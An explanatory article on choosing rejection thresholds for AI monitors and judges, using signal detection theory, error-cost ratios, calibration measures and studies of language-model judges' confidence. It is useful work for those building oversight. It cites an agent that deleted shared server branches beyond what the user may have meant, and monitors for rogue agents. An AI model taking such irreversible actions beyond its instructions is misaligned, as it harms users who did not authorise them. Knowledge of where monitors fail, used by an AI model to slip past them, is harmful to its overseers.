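# Setting decision thresholds for AI monitors whose confidence is miscalibrated

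## Scores, verdicts and the two kinds of error

An AI monitor is an AI system that examines what another system is about to do, or has just produced, and reports a score for how likely it is to be bad. A monitor that grades the quality of answers is usually called a judge. In both cases, somebody has to choose a threshold, and the system rejects any case that scores at or above it. Choosing the threshold is difficult when the scores cannot be read as probabilities and when one kind of mistake is far more harmful than the other.

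Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a typical case. A user asked Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository. Some branches exist only on the user's machine, and others are on a server that colleagues may share. The agent listed the branches on the server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local copies. Suppose a monitor scores the command 0.30 before it runs. The system must turn that score into a decision to run the command or block it. Such monitors are already in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced one for most of the company's subscription plans.

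### Counting the errors

Whether the deletion was bad depends on what the user meant, which someone has to determine afterwards. From here on, a bad case is one that the monitor should reject and a good case is one that it should accept, according to whatever label people have agreed to treat as the truth. A monitor makes a false accept (a miss, or false negative) when it accepts a bad case, and a false reject (a false alarm, or false positive) when it rejects a good one.

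Take a monitor that sees 10,000 actions a day, of which 100 are bad, and suppose that one day's verdicts come out like this:

| | Bad actions | Good actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 93 (caught) | 3,054 (false rejects) | 3,147 |
| Accepted | 7 (false accepts) | 6,846 | 6,853 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate, the share of all cases that are bad, is 1%. The catch rate, the share of bad cases that the monitor rejects, is 93%. The false-reject rate, the share of good cases that it rejects, is 3,054 out of 9,900, or 31%. Precision, the share of rejections that are correct, is only 93 out of 3,147, or 3%. A person reviewing this monitor's rejections would find about 33 mistakes for every real problem.

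Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If half of the actions were bad and the monitor kept the same catch rate and false-reject rate, its precision would be 75%. Accuracy has a similar weakness. This monitor is right on 69% of actions, whereas a monitor that accepted everything would be right on 99% and catch no bad actions.

### Evidence and the criterion

Signal detection theory explains where such a table comes from. Radar researchers did much of the early work on it in the 1940s and 1950s, and psychologists soon adopted it. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists uses as varied as memory tests, lie detection, jury decisions, medical diagnosis and factory inspection.

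The theory assumes that each case gives the observer some amount of evidence, which can be expressed as a single number. Bad cases tend to give more evidence than good ones, but both kinds vary, so their distributions overlap. The observer sets a criterion and rejects any case whose evidence is above it. In Stanislaw and Todorov's worked example, translated into the terms used here, the evidence from good cases follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evidence from bad cases follows one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. With the criterion at 0.5, the observer rejects 93.32% of bad cases and 30.85% of good ones, which are the rates used in the table above.

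Moving the line changes both rates together. A lower criterion catches more bad cases and turns away more good ones; a higher criterion does the reverse. Plotting the catch rate against the false-reject rate for every possible position gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. Four points on the curve for this monitor:

| Criterion on the evidence | Catch rate | False-reject rate | Precision at a 1% base rate |
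|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 30.9% | 3.0% |
| 1.0 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 5.1% |
| 1.5 | 69.1% | 6.7% | 9.5% |
| 2.0 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 18.2% |

Changing the criterion only moves the monitor along this curve. Catching more bad cases while rejecting fewer good ones requires evidence that separates the two better. The area under the curve, 0.92 here, measures that separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case presents more evidence than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

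Two further numbers describe a monitor's position, and both follow from a single pair of rates. Write H for the catch rate and FA for the false-reject rate (the letters stand for "hit" and "false alarm"). Let z turn a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve with that proportion below it, so that z(0.5) is 0. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The first, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the sensitivity, which is the distance between the means of the two distributions in standard deviations. The second, c, is the criterion's position relative to the midpoint between the two means. It is positive when the monitor is slow to reject and negative when it is quick to reject. In the example, z(0.9332) = 1.5 and z(0.3085) = −0.5, so d′ = 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 and c = −½(1.5 − 0.5) = −0.5, which puts the criterion half a standard deviation to the strict side of the midpoint.

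In a small test, a monitor may catch every bad case, which makes H equal to 1 and z(H) infinite. A common correction is to add a half to each count of rejections and one to the number of cases before dividing. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it throughout.

The formulas also assume that both distributions are normal with the same standard deviation. When this assumption fails, d′ changes as the criterion moves, even though the monitor's evidence has not changed. For example, if bad cases had a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, d′ would be 1.5 with the criterion at 0.5 and 2 with the criterion at 2. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that a single pair of rates cannot reveal a violation of the assumption. Detecting one requires graded ratings, which trace several points on the ROC curve.

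Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, ran that check on three small open language models. The models answered factual questions, and the evidence was the average log-probability that a model assigned to its own answer. With equal spread, the points would fall on a line of slope 1 after both rates were z-transformed. The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and sampling temperature, and mostly between 0.5 and 0.85, which means the evidence varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones. The models were answering trivia, not monitoring for harm, but the result is reason enough to treat equal spread as a convenient assumption and to check it wherever graded scores are available.

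### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

Separating sensitivity from criterion helps explain how two monitors with the same overall score can make different errors. Suppose a strict monitor and a lenient one both have a d′ of 2, with the strict one's criterion at 0.5 and the lenient one's at 1.5. Both have a balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad cases caught and the share of good cases accepted, of 81%. On the stream of 10,000 actions, the strict monitor lets 7 bad actions through and rejects 3,054 good ones, while the lenient monitor lets 31 through and rejects 661. Because the two are equally sensitive, someone who preferred the lenient monitor's mix of errors could get it by raising the strict monitor's threshold to 1.5.

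Dong and colleagues report two models that have similar accuracy but err in opposite directions. On When2Call, a benchmark in which a model must decide whether a request warrants calling a software tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini reached balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. The Gemma model rarely called the tool, even when it should have, and had a c of +0.76, where a positive c means reluctance to call. The Phi model called it on most examples, many of them wrongly, and had a c of −0.64. The Gemma model should call the tool more often and the Phi model less often, but the accuracy figures don't show this.

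The same researchers also shifted the criterion, c, within a single model. They added a fixed direction to the internal activations of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, which raised its rate of tool calls from 37% to 55% and lowered c from +0.39 to −0.13. Accuracy fell by only about three points, as the theory predicts when a shift mostly trades one error for the other.

Their comparison across tests matters more for setting a threshold. They measured 18 models on their own test and on four outside benchmarks about when to act. Sensitivity carried over to three of the four benchmarks, with correlations of about 0.7. The criterion's correlation was weak or close to zero on three benchmarks, and the moderate correlation on the fourth was based on three models. So a monitor that separates cases well on a public benchmark has a fair chance of doing so elsewhere, but its strictness on that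 benchmark is a poor guide to its strictness on the traffic it will monitor.

### Ranking well and being calibrated

So far the argument has placed the decision criterion on the monitor's internal evidence, but people outside the monitor see only the score. As long as the score rises whenever the evidence does, any criterion on the evidence has an equivalent threshold on the score. Squaring every score, for example, would turn 0.30 into 0.09 but leave the ROC curve unchanged, because the cases would stay in the same order. It would, however, change whether the scores can be taken at face value as probabilities.

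A monitor is calibrated if its scores match the actual frequency of bad cases, so that a fifth of the cases it scores at 20% are bad. The calibration curve c(p) gives the true share of bad cases among those with score p. (This c is unrelated to the criterion c.) One estimates the curve by grouping labelled cases with similar scores and counting the bad ones in each group. A calibrated monitor has c(p) = p at every score. A miscalibrated monitor overstates the risk where c(p) is below p and understates it where c(p) is above p.

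Ranking cases well and being calibrated are separate properties, and a monitor can have either without the other. Suppose a monitor gives every bad action a score of 0.30 and every good action a score of 0.20. Its ranking is perfect, and a threshold at 0.25 makes no errors. But the scores are badly wrong as probabilities, since c(0.30) is 1 and c(0.20) is 0, and rejecting only actions scored above 0.5 would let every bad action through. Suppose another monitor gives every action a score of 0.01. With a base rate of 1% it is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold would either accept every action or reject every action. Cacioli makes the general point that perfect calibration is compatible with zero sensitivity.

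The constant monitor is useless, yet it does better than the perfect ranker on two common measures of score quality, for which lower is better. Expected calibration error groups cases by score and averages the gap between each group's average score and its share of bad cases, weighted by group size. It is 0 for the constant monitor and 0.205 for the perfect ranker. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting a bad case as 1 and a good case as 0. It is 0.0099 for the constant monitor and 0.0445 for the perfect ranker.

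The Brier score does at least contain the missing information. It equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for resolution (how far the groups' shares of bad cases spread around the base rate), plus a term that depends only on the base rate. The perfect ranker has the largest possible resolution credit, 0.0099, but a miscalibration penalty of 0.0445. For the constant monitor, both are zero. Yet the perfect ranker is easy to repair by reading 0.30 as 1 and 0.20 as 0, while no relabelling would improve the constant monitor.

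Cacioli's comparison of two real models supports the same point, but less clearly than the invented monitors do. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had the lower calibration error, 0.089 against 0.112 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, while Mistral had the higher sensitivity on a version of d′ that allows for unequal spread. But Mistral's sensitivity changed considerably depending on how the scores were grouped. The area under the ROC curve held steady, and it was higher for Llama, at 0.773 against 0.713.

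Neither measure shows where to set a threshold, because that depends on how bad each kind of error is, which neither formula includes. Both measures also average over all cases, but an error in a score changes the verdict only if it moves the score across the threshold. Good actions account for 0.198 of the perfect ranker's calibration error of 0.205, because there are 99 of them for every bad one. A monitor can also have a low calibration error overall and still give inaccurate scores in the narrow band near the threshold.

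### The running example

The running example is the stream of 10,000 actions, of which 100 a day are bad. The evidence is normally distributed with equal variance for good and bad actions, and d′ is 2, so the monitor can operate at any point on the ROC curve above. A false accept costs 50 and a false reject costs 1, in any convenient unit, such as minutes of an engineer's time. C_FA and C_FR denote these costs, and FA stands for "false accept" here, unlike in the formula for d′.

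All of these figures are invented. The evidence for a typical bad action sits at 2, the mean for bad actions, where the bad curve is about 7.4 times as high as the good curve. But there are 99 good actions for every bad one, so only about 7% of the actions with that much evidence are bad, and a perfectly calibrated monitor would give the typical bad action a score of 0.07.

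## Deriving the threshold from the costs of errors

The typical bad action has a calibrated score of 0.07, which means that an action with that score is 93% likely to be good. The system should still reject it, because a false accept is 50 times as bad as a false reject.

### The rule for a probability

Suppose for now that scores are true probabilities, and let p be the probability that a particular action is bad. Accepting it does damage only if it is bad, so the expected cost of accepting is p × C_FA. Rejecting it does damage only if it is good, so the expected cost of rejecting is (1 − p) × C_FR. Rejecting is at least as cheap when

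(1 − p) × C_FR ≤ p × C_FA

Adding p × C_FR to both sides and dividing by C_FA + C_FR gives the rule: reject when

p ≥ C_FR / (C_FA + C_FR)

If accepting a bad action costs 50 and rejecting a good one costs 1, the threshold for rejection is a 1/51 probability that the action is bad, just under 2%. The typical bad action, at a probability of about 7%, has an expected cost of about 3.5 if accepted and about 0.93 if rejected.

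Elkan (2001) set out this rule for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Under this rule, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so multiplying both by ten does not change the threshold. If the costs are equal, the threshold is 50%, as Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) note in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*. Elkan points out that standard learning algorithms implicitly use this threshold. If a false accept is the less costly error, the threshold rises above 50%. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), on the allocation of donated kidneys, uses a threshold of 2/3 because it sets the cost of a false negative at half that of a false positive.

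The monitor scored the earlier command, which deletes branches on a shared server, at 0.30. If that score is a true probability, the odds of harm are 3 to 7. The system should therefore block the command unless running a harmful deletion costs less than about 2.3 times as much as blocking a harmless one, which is unlikely because deletion is irreversible.

Correct verdicts can also have costs and benefits. The rule still works if C_FA is how much worse it is to accept a bad case than to reject it, and C_FR is how much worse it is to reject a good case than to accept it. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) calculates costs the same way, subtracting each action's payoff from the best payoff available in that state. It also reports that language models without special training fail at this kind of two-way choice, which is a reason to do the cost arithmetic in ordinary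 code instead of having the monitor do it.

Elkan warns against measuring costs from inconsistent baselines. A public dataset of German bank loans assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults, 1 to refusing one who would have repaid, and 0 to everything else. But refusing a loan leaves the bank's cash unchanged whoever the customer is, so the 1 should be counted as a profit on repaid loans instead. Both versions give a threshold of 1/6 for the probability of default, because the difference between lending and refusing is the same in each. However, the published costs give the wrong difference between totals. The bank's assets differ by 8 between a day with one case of each of the four outcomes and a day with four repaid loans, but the published costs differ by only 6. Someone comparing a monitor's total costs across days with different mixes of cases could make the same mistake.

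### The same rule on the evidence

Signal detection theory's version of the rule sets a threshold on the evidence. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit this version to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox in 1954, and Green and Swets applied the theory to perception in their 1966 textbook. The rule uses the likelihood ratio L, the height of the bad curve divided by the height of the good curve at the evidence observed. At the mean for bad actions, L is the 7.4 that produced the score of 0.07.

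Bayes' rule connects L to the probability p:

p / (1 − p) = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × L

In odds, the cost rule is to reject when p / (1 − p) is at least C_FR / C_FA. Substituting the right-hand side of Bayes' rule and rearranging gives

L ≥ [(1 − base rate) / base rate] × (C_FR / C_FA)

The two conditions therefore select the same actions. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, make this substitution for an observer who only wants to be right as often as possible, which means a cost ratio of 1.

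A calibrated probability already includes the base rate, so if bad actions become ten times rarer, the scores fall and the threshold stays at 1/51. The likelihood ratio L doesn't include the base rate, so the threshold on L has to account for it and would rise about tenfold. An engineer who also adjusts the threshold on a calibrated probability for rarity counts the base rate twice. The opposite mistake is to trust probabilities calibrated on a test set where half the cases were bad when only 1% are bad in the monitored stream, since those probabilities still reflect the test set's base rate.

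### Solving the running example

The threshold on the likelihood ratio is 99 × (1/50), or 1.98. For two normal curves with equal spread, Maniscalco and colleagues derive the criterion that meets such a threshold. In the terms used here it is

c = [ln((1 − base rate) / base rate) + ln(C_FR / C_FA)] / d′

which comes to (4.60 − 3.91) / 2, or 0.34. Since c counts from the midpoint between the two means, which is at 1, the criterion on the evidence is 1.34.

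The sign is positive, which favors accepting, because good actions outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1. This outweighs the cost of a false accept, which is 50 times that of a false reject. The formula also divides by d′, so a less sensitive monitor needs a criterion further from the midpoint. At a d′ of 1, c would be 0.68, but the threshold on the probability would still be 1/51.

Here is what several policies cost per day, averaged over many days:

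| Policy | Criterion | Good actions rejected | Bad actions accepted | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject at 1/51 or more | 1.34 | 890 | 25.5 | 2,165 |
| Reject at 50% or more | 3.30 | 5 | 90.3 | 4,519 |
| Accept everything | none | 0 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Reject everything | none | 9,900 | 0 | 9,900 |

A 50% threshold lowers the cost by less than a tenth compared with having no monitor, although the monitor's evidence is the same in every row.

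The daily cost changes slowly near the optimal threshold. If the designer sets the threshold for a ratio of 25 when the true ratio is 50, the cost rises to about 2,340, or 8% above the minimum. Setting it for a ratio of 100 instead raises the cost to about 2,370. An estimate of the ratio within a factor of two is good enough here, which helps because these estimates are often rough.

### Why most rejections can be wrong

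At the optimal threshold, the monitor rejects about 964 actions a day, of which 74.5 are bad, so its precision is just under 8%. Many engineers would raise the threshold after seeing that figure.

They would be wrong to do so if the costs are right. The monitor rejects about 12 good actions for each bad one it catches, so it incurs a cost of 12 to avoid a cost of 50. At the threshold itself, it rejects 50 good actions for every bad one it catches, and the costs balance. Precision averages over all rejections, including those far above the threshold, so it is always higher than the probability at which the monitor starts rejecting. As *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) observes about medicine, a low probability can count as high risk if a miss is costly enough.

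Low precision can also be a sign of a bad monitor, which can be checked by comparing the precision with the base rate. *StepShield* (2026) tested monitors for rogue AI agents on a set in which 8.1% of cases were rogue. A pattern-matching monitor called StaticGuard caught 86% of the rogue cases but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones. Its precision was 8.9%, and the paper calls it "operationally useless". That is slightly higher than the precision in the running example, but a StaticGuard flag raises the probability that a case is rogue only from 8.1% to 8.9%, whereas a rejection in the running example raises the probability of trouble from 1% to almost 8%.

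At those rates, StaticGuard beats accepting everything only if a false accept costs more than about 10 times as much as a false reject, and it beats rejecting everything only if a false accept costs less than about 18 times as much. *StepShield*'s language-model judge, which caught 95.4% with a false-reject rate of 5.6%, beats both policies at any cost ratio between about 0.7 and 230.

### Where the costs come from

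The most direct way to weigh an error is to trace its consequences. If an agent can respond to a block by choosing a safer command, a false reject means only one retry. If the block halts an overnight job until someone wakes up, the job loses hours. *ScopeJudge* (2026) takes this approach for judges that vet the actions of offensive security agents, which probe computer systems for weaknesses. There, a false accept lets an action outside the authorised scope run, while a false reject only sends a legitimate action to a person. In large numbers, however, those referrals risk "approval fatigue", which complicates the rule because it assumes that the 900th false reject of the day does only as much harm as the first. If the running example's unit is a minute of an engineer's time, 890 false rejects already take up almost 15 hours a day.

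Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's illustrative figures for card payments, refusing a fraudulent payment gains $20, refusing a legitimate one loses $20, approving a legitimate one gains 2% of its value, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The rule then gives a threshold of 34% for a $20 payment, 15% for $100 and 2.3% for $5,000. It makes equal sense for a monitor of coding agents to apply a lower threshold to deletions on a shared server than to deletions on the user's own machine.

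When nobody can say how much worse one error is than the other, it may be possible to infer this from an existing threshold. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) starts from the assumption that the risk at which a patient would choose treatment reflects how that patient weighs the two errors. A threshold of p_t implies that one false accept is as bad as (1 − p_t) / p_t false rejects, so a threshold of 10% implies a ratio of 9. The ratio can also be inferred from a criterion. For the strict and lenient monitors compared earlier, with criteria of 0.5 and 1.5, the implied ratios are about 270 and 36. Someone who finds a ratio of 270 absurdly high would want a less strict monitor.

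The inference fails if nobody weighed the costs of errors. Swets and colleagues describe HIV tests whose thresholds were set for screening donated blood and stayed the same when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people.

Asking a concrete question is often easier than asking for a ratio. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives the example of a urologist who would perform no more than 10 biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. The urologist would therefore accept at most nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, so the ratio is 9 and the threshold is 10%. The question should be about cases at a single level of risk. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019), for example, the doctor has in mind patients with similar health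 and similar attitudes to the risks. An engineer who answers from all past rejections will give an average instead. In the running example that average is 13 rejections per catch, and using 1/13 as the threshold would raise the daily cost to about 2,800.

### When people disagree about the ratio

Reasonable people will give different answers, and sometimes the difference has no effect on the decision. A decision curve is a way to find out. It plots a policy's net benefit at each threshold probability in the range that people defend:

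Net benefit = (bad cases caught / all cases) − (good cases rejected / all cases) × p_t / (1 − p_t)

The last factor equals C_FR / C_FA, so the formula converts false rejects into the number of catches they cancel out. Accepting everything has a net benefit of zero.

In the worked example from 2016, 100 men have raised levels of a blood protein linked to prostate cancer, and 25 of them have high-grade disease. A new marker is positive in 72 of the men, including 22 of the 25. At a threshold of 10%, where the ratio is 9, giving every man a biopsy has a net benefit of 16.7 per 100 men, and giving one only to marker-positive men has a net benefit of 16.4, so using the marker is slightly worse. At a threshold of 20%, where the ratio is 4, using the marker is better, with a net benefit of 9.5 compared with 6.25. The urologist in the example defends a range of thresholds from 5% to 20%, because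 nobody should have a biopsy at a risk below 5% and few patients would refuse one at a risk above 20%. The marker is therefore useful for only some of the patients whose thresholds fall within that range.

The strict and lenient monitors can go through the same test. These are net benefits for the running example's 10,000 actions, expressed as bad actions caught per day:

| C_FA / C_FR | Threshold probability | Strict monitor | Lenient monitor | Reject everything |
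|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | −59 | 36 | −395 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 32 | 56 | −98 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 78 | 66 | 51 |

The lenient monitor is better at any ratio below 99, so a security team that puts the ratio at 80 and a product team that puts it at 20 can both choose it without resolving their disagreement. If the security team puts the ratio at 200, they do have to resolve it, because the strict monitor is better at 200 but worse than no monitor at 20. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* also reports results across a range of cost ratios, using seven values from 0.1 to 9 that the researchers fixed in advance. Fixing the range in advance matters because a wide enough range will contain some ratio that favours almost any monitor.

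### OpenAI's formula for a code reviewer

OpenAI runs an AI reviewer that comments on proposed changes to code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that they want it to raise the findings that maximise

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

C_saved is the cost that a correct finding saves, C_verification is the cost of a person checking the finding, and C_false alarm is the further damage if the finding is wrong. The checking cost applies either way. Setting the expression to zero and solving for P(correct) shows that a finding is worth raising when its probability of being correct is at least

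(C_verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm)

This is the ordinary cost rule, with C_FR equal to the checking cost plus the false-alarm damage, and C_FA equal to the saving minus the checking cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that a bug would waste 60 minutes, checking takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm does a further 10 minutes' worth of damage. The threshold is then 15/70, or 21%. For a flaw that would waste only 10 minutes, the threshold is 75%. If a flaw would waste less than 5 minutes, the reviewer should not report it even when certain. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

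They put precision first and accepted "modestly reduced recall" (a lower catch rate) because people bypass a noisy or slow defence, which then catches nothing. They want the opposite balance in the checks that grade code during training, where over-flagging is acceptable. In deployment, code authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. That is only a rough stand-in for precision, because an author may ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one, but it is far above the running example's 8%.

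The preference fits the cost rule if the cost of a false alarm includes lost trust, since a developer who stops reading the comments also misses the correct ones. The cost of lost trust depends on how noisy the reviewer is overall, so no fixed cost per error captures it exactly. Trębacz and colleagues call their own balance an "opinionated guess" that users should be able to change. Their argument is weaker for a monitor that blocks actions automatically, because such a monitor doesn't depend on anyone reading its output, although users may still switch it off. And a test or a colleague can still catch a bug that a code reviewer misses, whereas a deletion command runs with no further check once the monitor accepts it.

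### Caps and capacity limits

A company may be unable to say how many blocked commands are as bad as one leaked customer database, yet be quite sure that its users will tolerate blocks on at most 1% of their legitimate commands. It can then cap the false-reject rate at 1% and catch as many bad actions as the cap allows. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that the best policy under such a cap is again a threshold on the likelihood ratio, L. Blocking actions with the highest L catches the most bad actions per false reject, so the monitor should block those first and work down until the false-reject rate reaches the cap.

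Limited review capacity leads to the same kind of policy. If people can examine only 200 rejections a day, the monitor should send them the 200 actions with the highest scores. Swets and colleagues raise this problem when discussing the search for cracks in aircraft wings. Missed cracks can kill people, which is a reason to flag freely, but cracks are so rare that even fairly strict thresholds can produce an "unworkable" number of false positives.

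Each of these policies ends in some threshold on L, so each implies a cost ratio, whether or not anyone meant it to. Dividing the odds against a bad case, 99 to 1 here, by the L at the threshold gives C_FA / C_FR:

| Policy | Good actions rejected | Bad actions accepted | Implied C_FA / C_FR | Daily cost if the true ratio is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject at most 1% of good actions | 99 | 63 | 7 | 3,240 |
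| Reject 200 actions a day | 156 | 56 | 10 | 2,950 |
| Reject at most 10% of good actions | 990 | 24 | 56 | 2,170 |
| Catch at least 95% of bad actions | 3,576 | 5 | 360 | 3,830 |

The implied ratio helps show whether a capacity limit is too tight. The 200th action on the reviewers' list has about a 9% chance of being bad. At the true costs, examining one more action like it would save about 3.7 units on balance, so hiring another reviewer is worthwhile if each extra review costs less than that.

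A cap has several advantages. People don't have to put a number on how bad a catastrophe would be. A cap is easy to state in a contract and to audit afterwards, and checking a cap on false rejects requires only good cases, which are plentiful. Swets and colleagues accept a cap as a legitimate goal when someone can say that a certain false-positive rate is tolerable and anything higher is not. Users' patience may work like that, with little harm done up to some level of annoyance and a great deal beyond it.

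The main objection to a cap is that it implies a ratio between the seriousness of the two errors that nobody has examined, and that ratio changes with the base rate. With 1% of actions bad, the 1% cap on false rejects implies that a false accept is 7 times as serious as a false reject. If bad actions became ten times rarer, the same cap would imply a ratio of 70. If they rose to 10% of the stream, perhaps because someone was attacking the system, it would imply 0.6, making letting an attack through the less serious error. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), writing about how much evidence scientists should demand before accepting a claim, argue that nobody can set such a threshold without considering base rates.

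A cap on the false omission rate, the share of accepted cases that are bad, has a different weakness. When bad cases are rare, this rate is low whatever the monitor does. In the running example, accepting everything would satisfy a cap of 1%, while the cost-optimal threshold brings the rate down to 0.28%. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) uses the rate for filtering prompts and messages, and it does measure what gets through the filter, which is often what people care about. Still, whoever sets a cap of any kind should work out the cost ratio it implies at the current base rate and ask whether they would defend that ratio openly.

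## Getting a risk estimate from an AI judge

The cost rule turns a probability into a verdict, so it first needs a probability from the monitor. A language model produces text, but there are several ways to get a number from that text or from the calculation behind it. The score of 0.30 for the branch-deletion command could have come from any of four methods, and its meaning would differ slightly with each.

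### Four sources for the same number

The first method reads the model's token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a number called a logit for every token that could come next. If the monitor has to answer "block" or "allow", the score is

score = e^(logit of "block") / [e^(logit of "block") + e^(logit of "allow")]

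A score of 0.30 means the logit for "block" was about 0.85 below the logit for "allow". Getting a score takes only one call to the judge, and the score can take any value between 0 and 1. G-Eval (2023) extends the idea to rating scales by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities.

The drawback of token probabilities is that some models don't provide them. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists what the main providers offer. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position. GPT-5 returned none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return five, but only in some configurations. Google withdrew the feature with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered it for Claude. Upgrading a monitor may therefore remove the token probabilities it depends on.

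Another problem is that token probabilities can rise with an answer's fluency as well as its truth. Cacioli scored whole answers to trivia questions by their average log-probability. The models' own wrong answers, which were fluent, usually scored at least as high as correct answers supplied from outside, though the same measure separated correct answers from random wrong ones well. A one-word verdict is less prone to this problem than a long answer.

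A stated confidence avoids the access problem, because the engineer only has to ask the model to write a number. The model usually gives a verdict and then its confidence in that verdict from 0 to 100. The engineer converts this to a risk score, so "block" with a confidence of 80 becomes 0.80, and "allow" with a confidence of 80 becomes 0.20. Hsiao notes from earlier research that stated confidences tend to be too high and to cluster on a few round numbers.

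Clustering is most harmful when the threshold is extreme. The running example has a threshold of 1/51, just under 2%. A judge that answers in multiples of five cannot express a risk between 0% and 5%, so it accepts an action only when it is 100% confident that the action is good. The rubric that Hsiao gave to judges describes every confidence from 95 to 100 as "absolutely certain", a range that includes the threshold of about 98% confidence. Recalibration can correct the risk estimate for a score of 5%, but all actions with that score will still get the same estimate.

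The third method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and count the answers. Three votes to block out of ten give a score of 0.30. This works with any model, but it multiplies the compute needed for each case, and ten samples allow only eleven different scores. At a threshold of 1/51, a single vote to block is enough to reject the case. The count measures how consistently the model reaches a verdict, so if the model makes the same mistake every time, the score shows complete certainty.

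Some models return a probability for each label and write no text. Dong and colleagues tested one, TypeSafe AI's JEV. Such a model doesn't favour round numbers or a particular answer word, but one has to be available for the task, and its probabilities still need checking. JEV was biased against approving actions, as were most of the text-writing models in the same study.

### How miscalibrated the scores are

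Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the first three methods on 14 models from 2024 and 2025. The test was JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers to questions in reasoning, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. One answer in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong, and the judge has to pick the better one. Here are the calibration errors of six of the models, in percentage points:

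| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Agreement across ten samples | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77% | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 18 | 35 | not available |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26 | 35 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39 | 47 | 45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42% | 47 | 54 | 54 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 74 | 69 | 65 |

The median error for stated confidence across all 14 models was about 31 points, and most models were overconfident when they gave high confidence. GPT-4o picked the right answer half the time when stating its confidence, which is no better than chance. If its errors all ran towards overconfidence, its ten samples agreed with one another about 97% of the time. GPT-4.1 put 38% of the pairs within ten points of either end of the confidence scale and got one in six of those wrong. An error rate that high is a serious problem for a cost rule that accepts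 an action only when the risk is very low.

Neither of the more elaborate methods reliably beat asking the judge for a number. Stated confidence had a lower calibration error than ten-sample agreement for nine of the 14 models, and lower than token probabilities for six of the eight that offered both. Combining judges helped more. When Qwen3-235B read the verdicts and explanations of several judges before giving its own, its calibration error fell from 12 points to 6 and accuracy rose from 77% to 86%. But GPT-4o got slightly worse in the same role. A weighted vote that ignored the explanations had a calibration error of 8 points.

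There are two reasons to treat these figures with some caution. Four of the 14 models scored clearly below the 50% that guessing would give on a choice between two options, and Tian and colleagues do not explain why. A scoring fault that lowered accuracy would raise the calibration error by about as much. The pairs are also hard by design, so a judge that is about 90% confident in everything will have a far higher calibration error here than on easier work.

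Hsiao's results show how large that effect can be. On AggreFact, where the judge decides whether a source document supports a claim, the calibration error of GPT-4o's stated confidence was 8 points, compared with 39 on JudgeBench. The error was also lower on AggreFact for GPT-4.1 (11 points, compared with 26) and Claude Sonnet 4 (8, compared with 18), though the prompts differed as well as the tasks. A judge's calibration error on one task is therefore weak evidence of how far to trust it on another.

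### A warning about overconfidence

Hsiao tried to improve judges' stated confidence with a better prompt. The study covered 18 models, and its main calibration test used ten leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 2,700 AggreFact examples, 300 from each of nine tasks. Each judge answered True or False and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 in a single call. The baseline prompt contained only the task and a rubric for the confidence scale. The full prompt added a warning that begins "You have been consistently overconfident in past evaluations" and an instruction to argue for True, then for False, before deciding.

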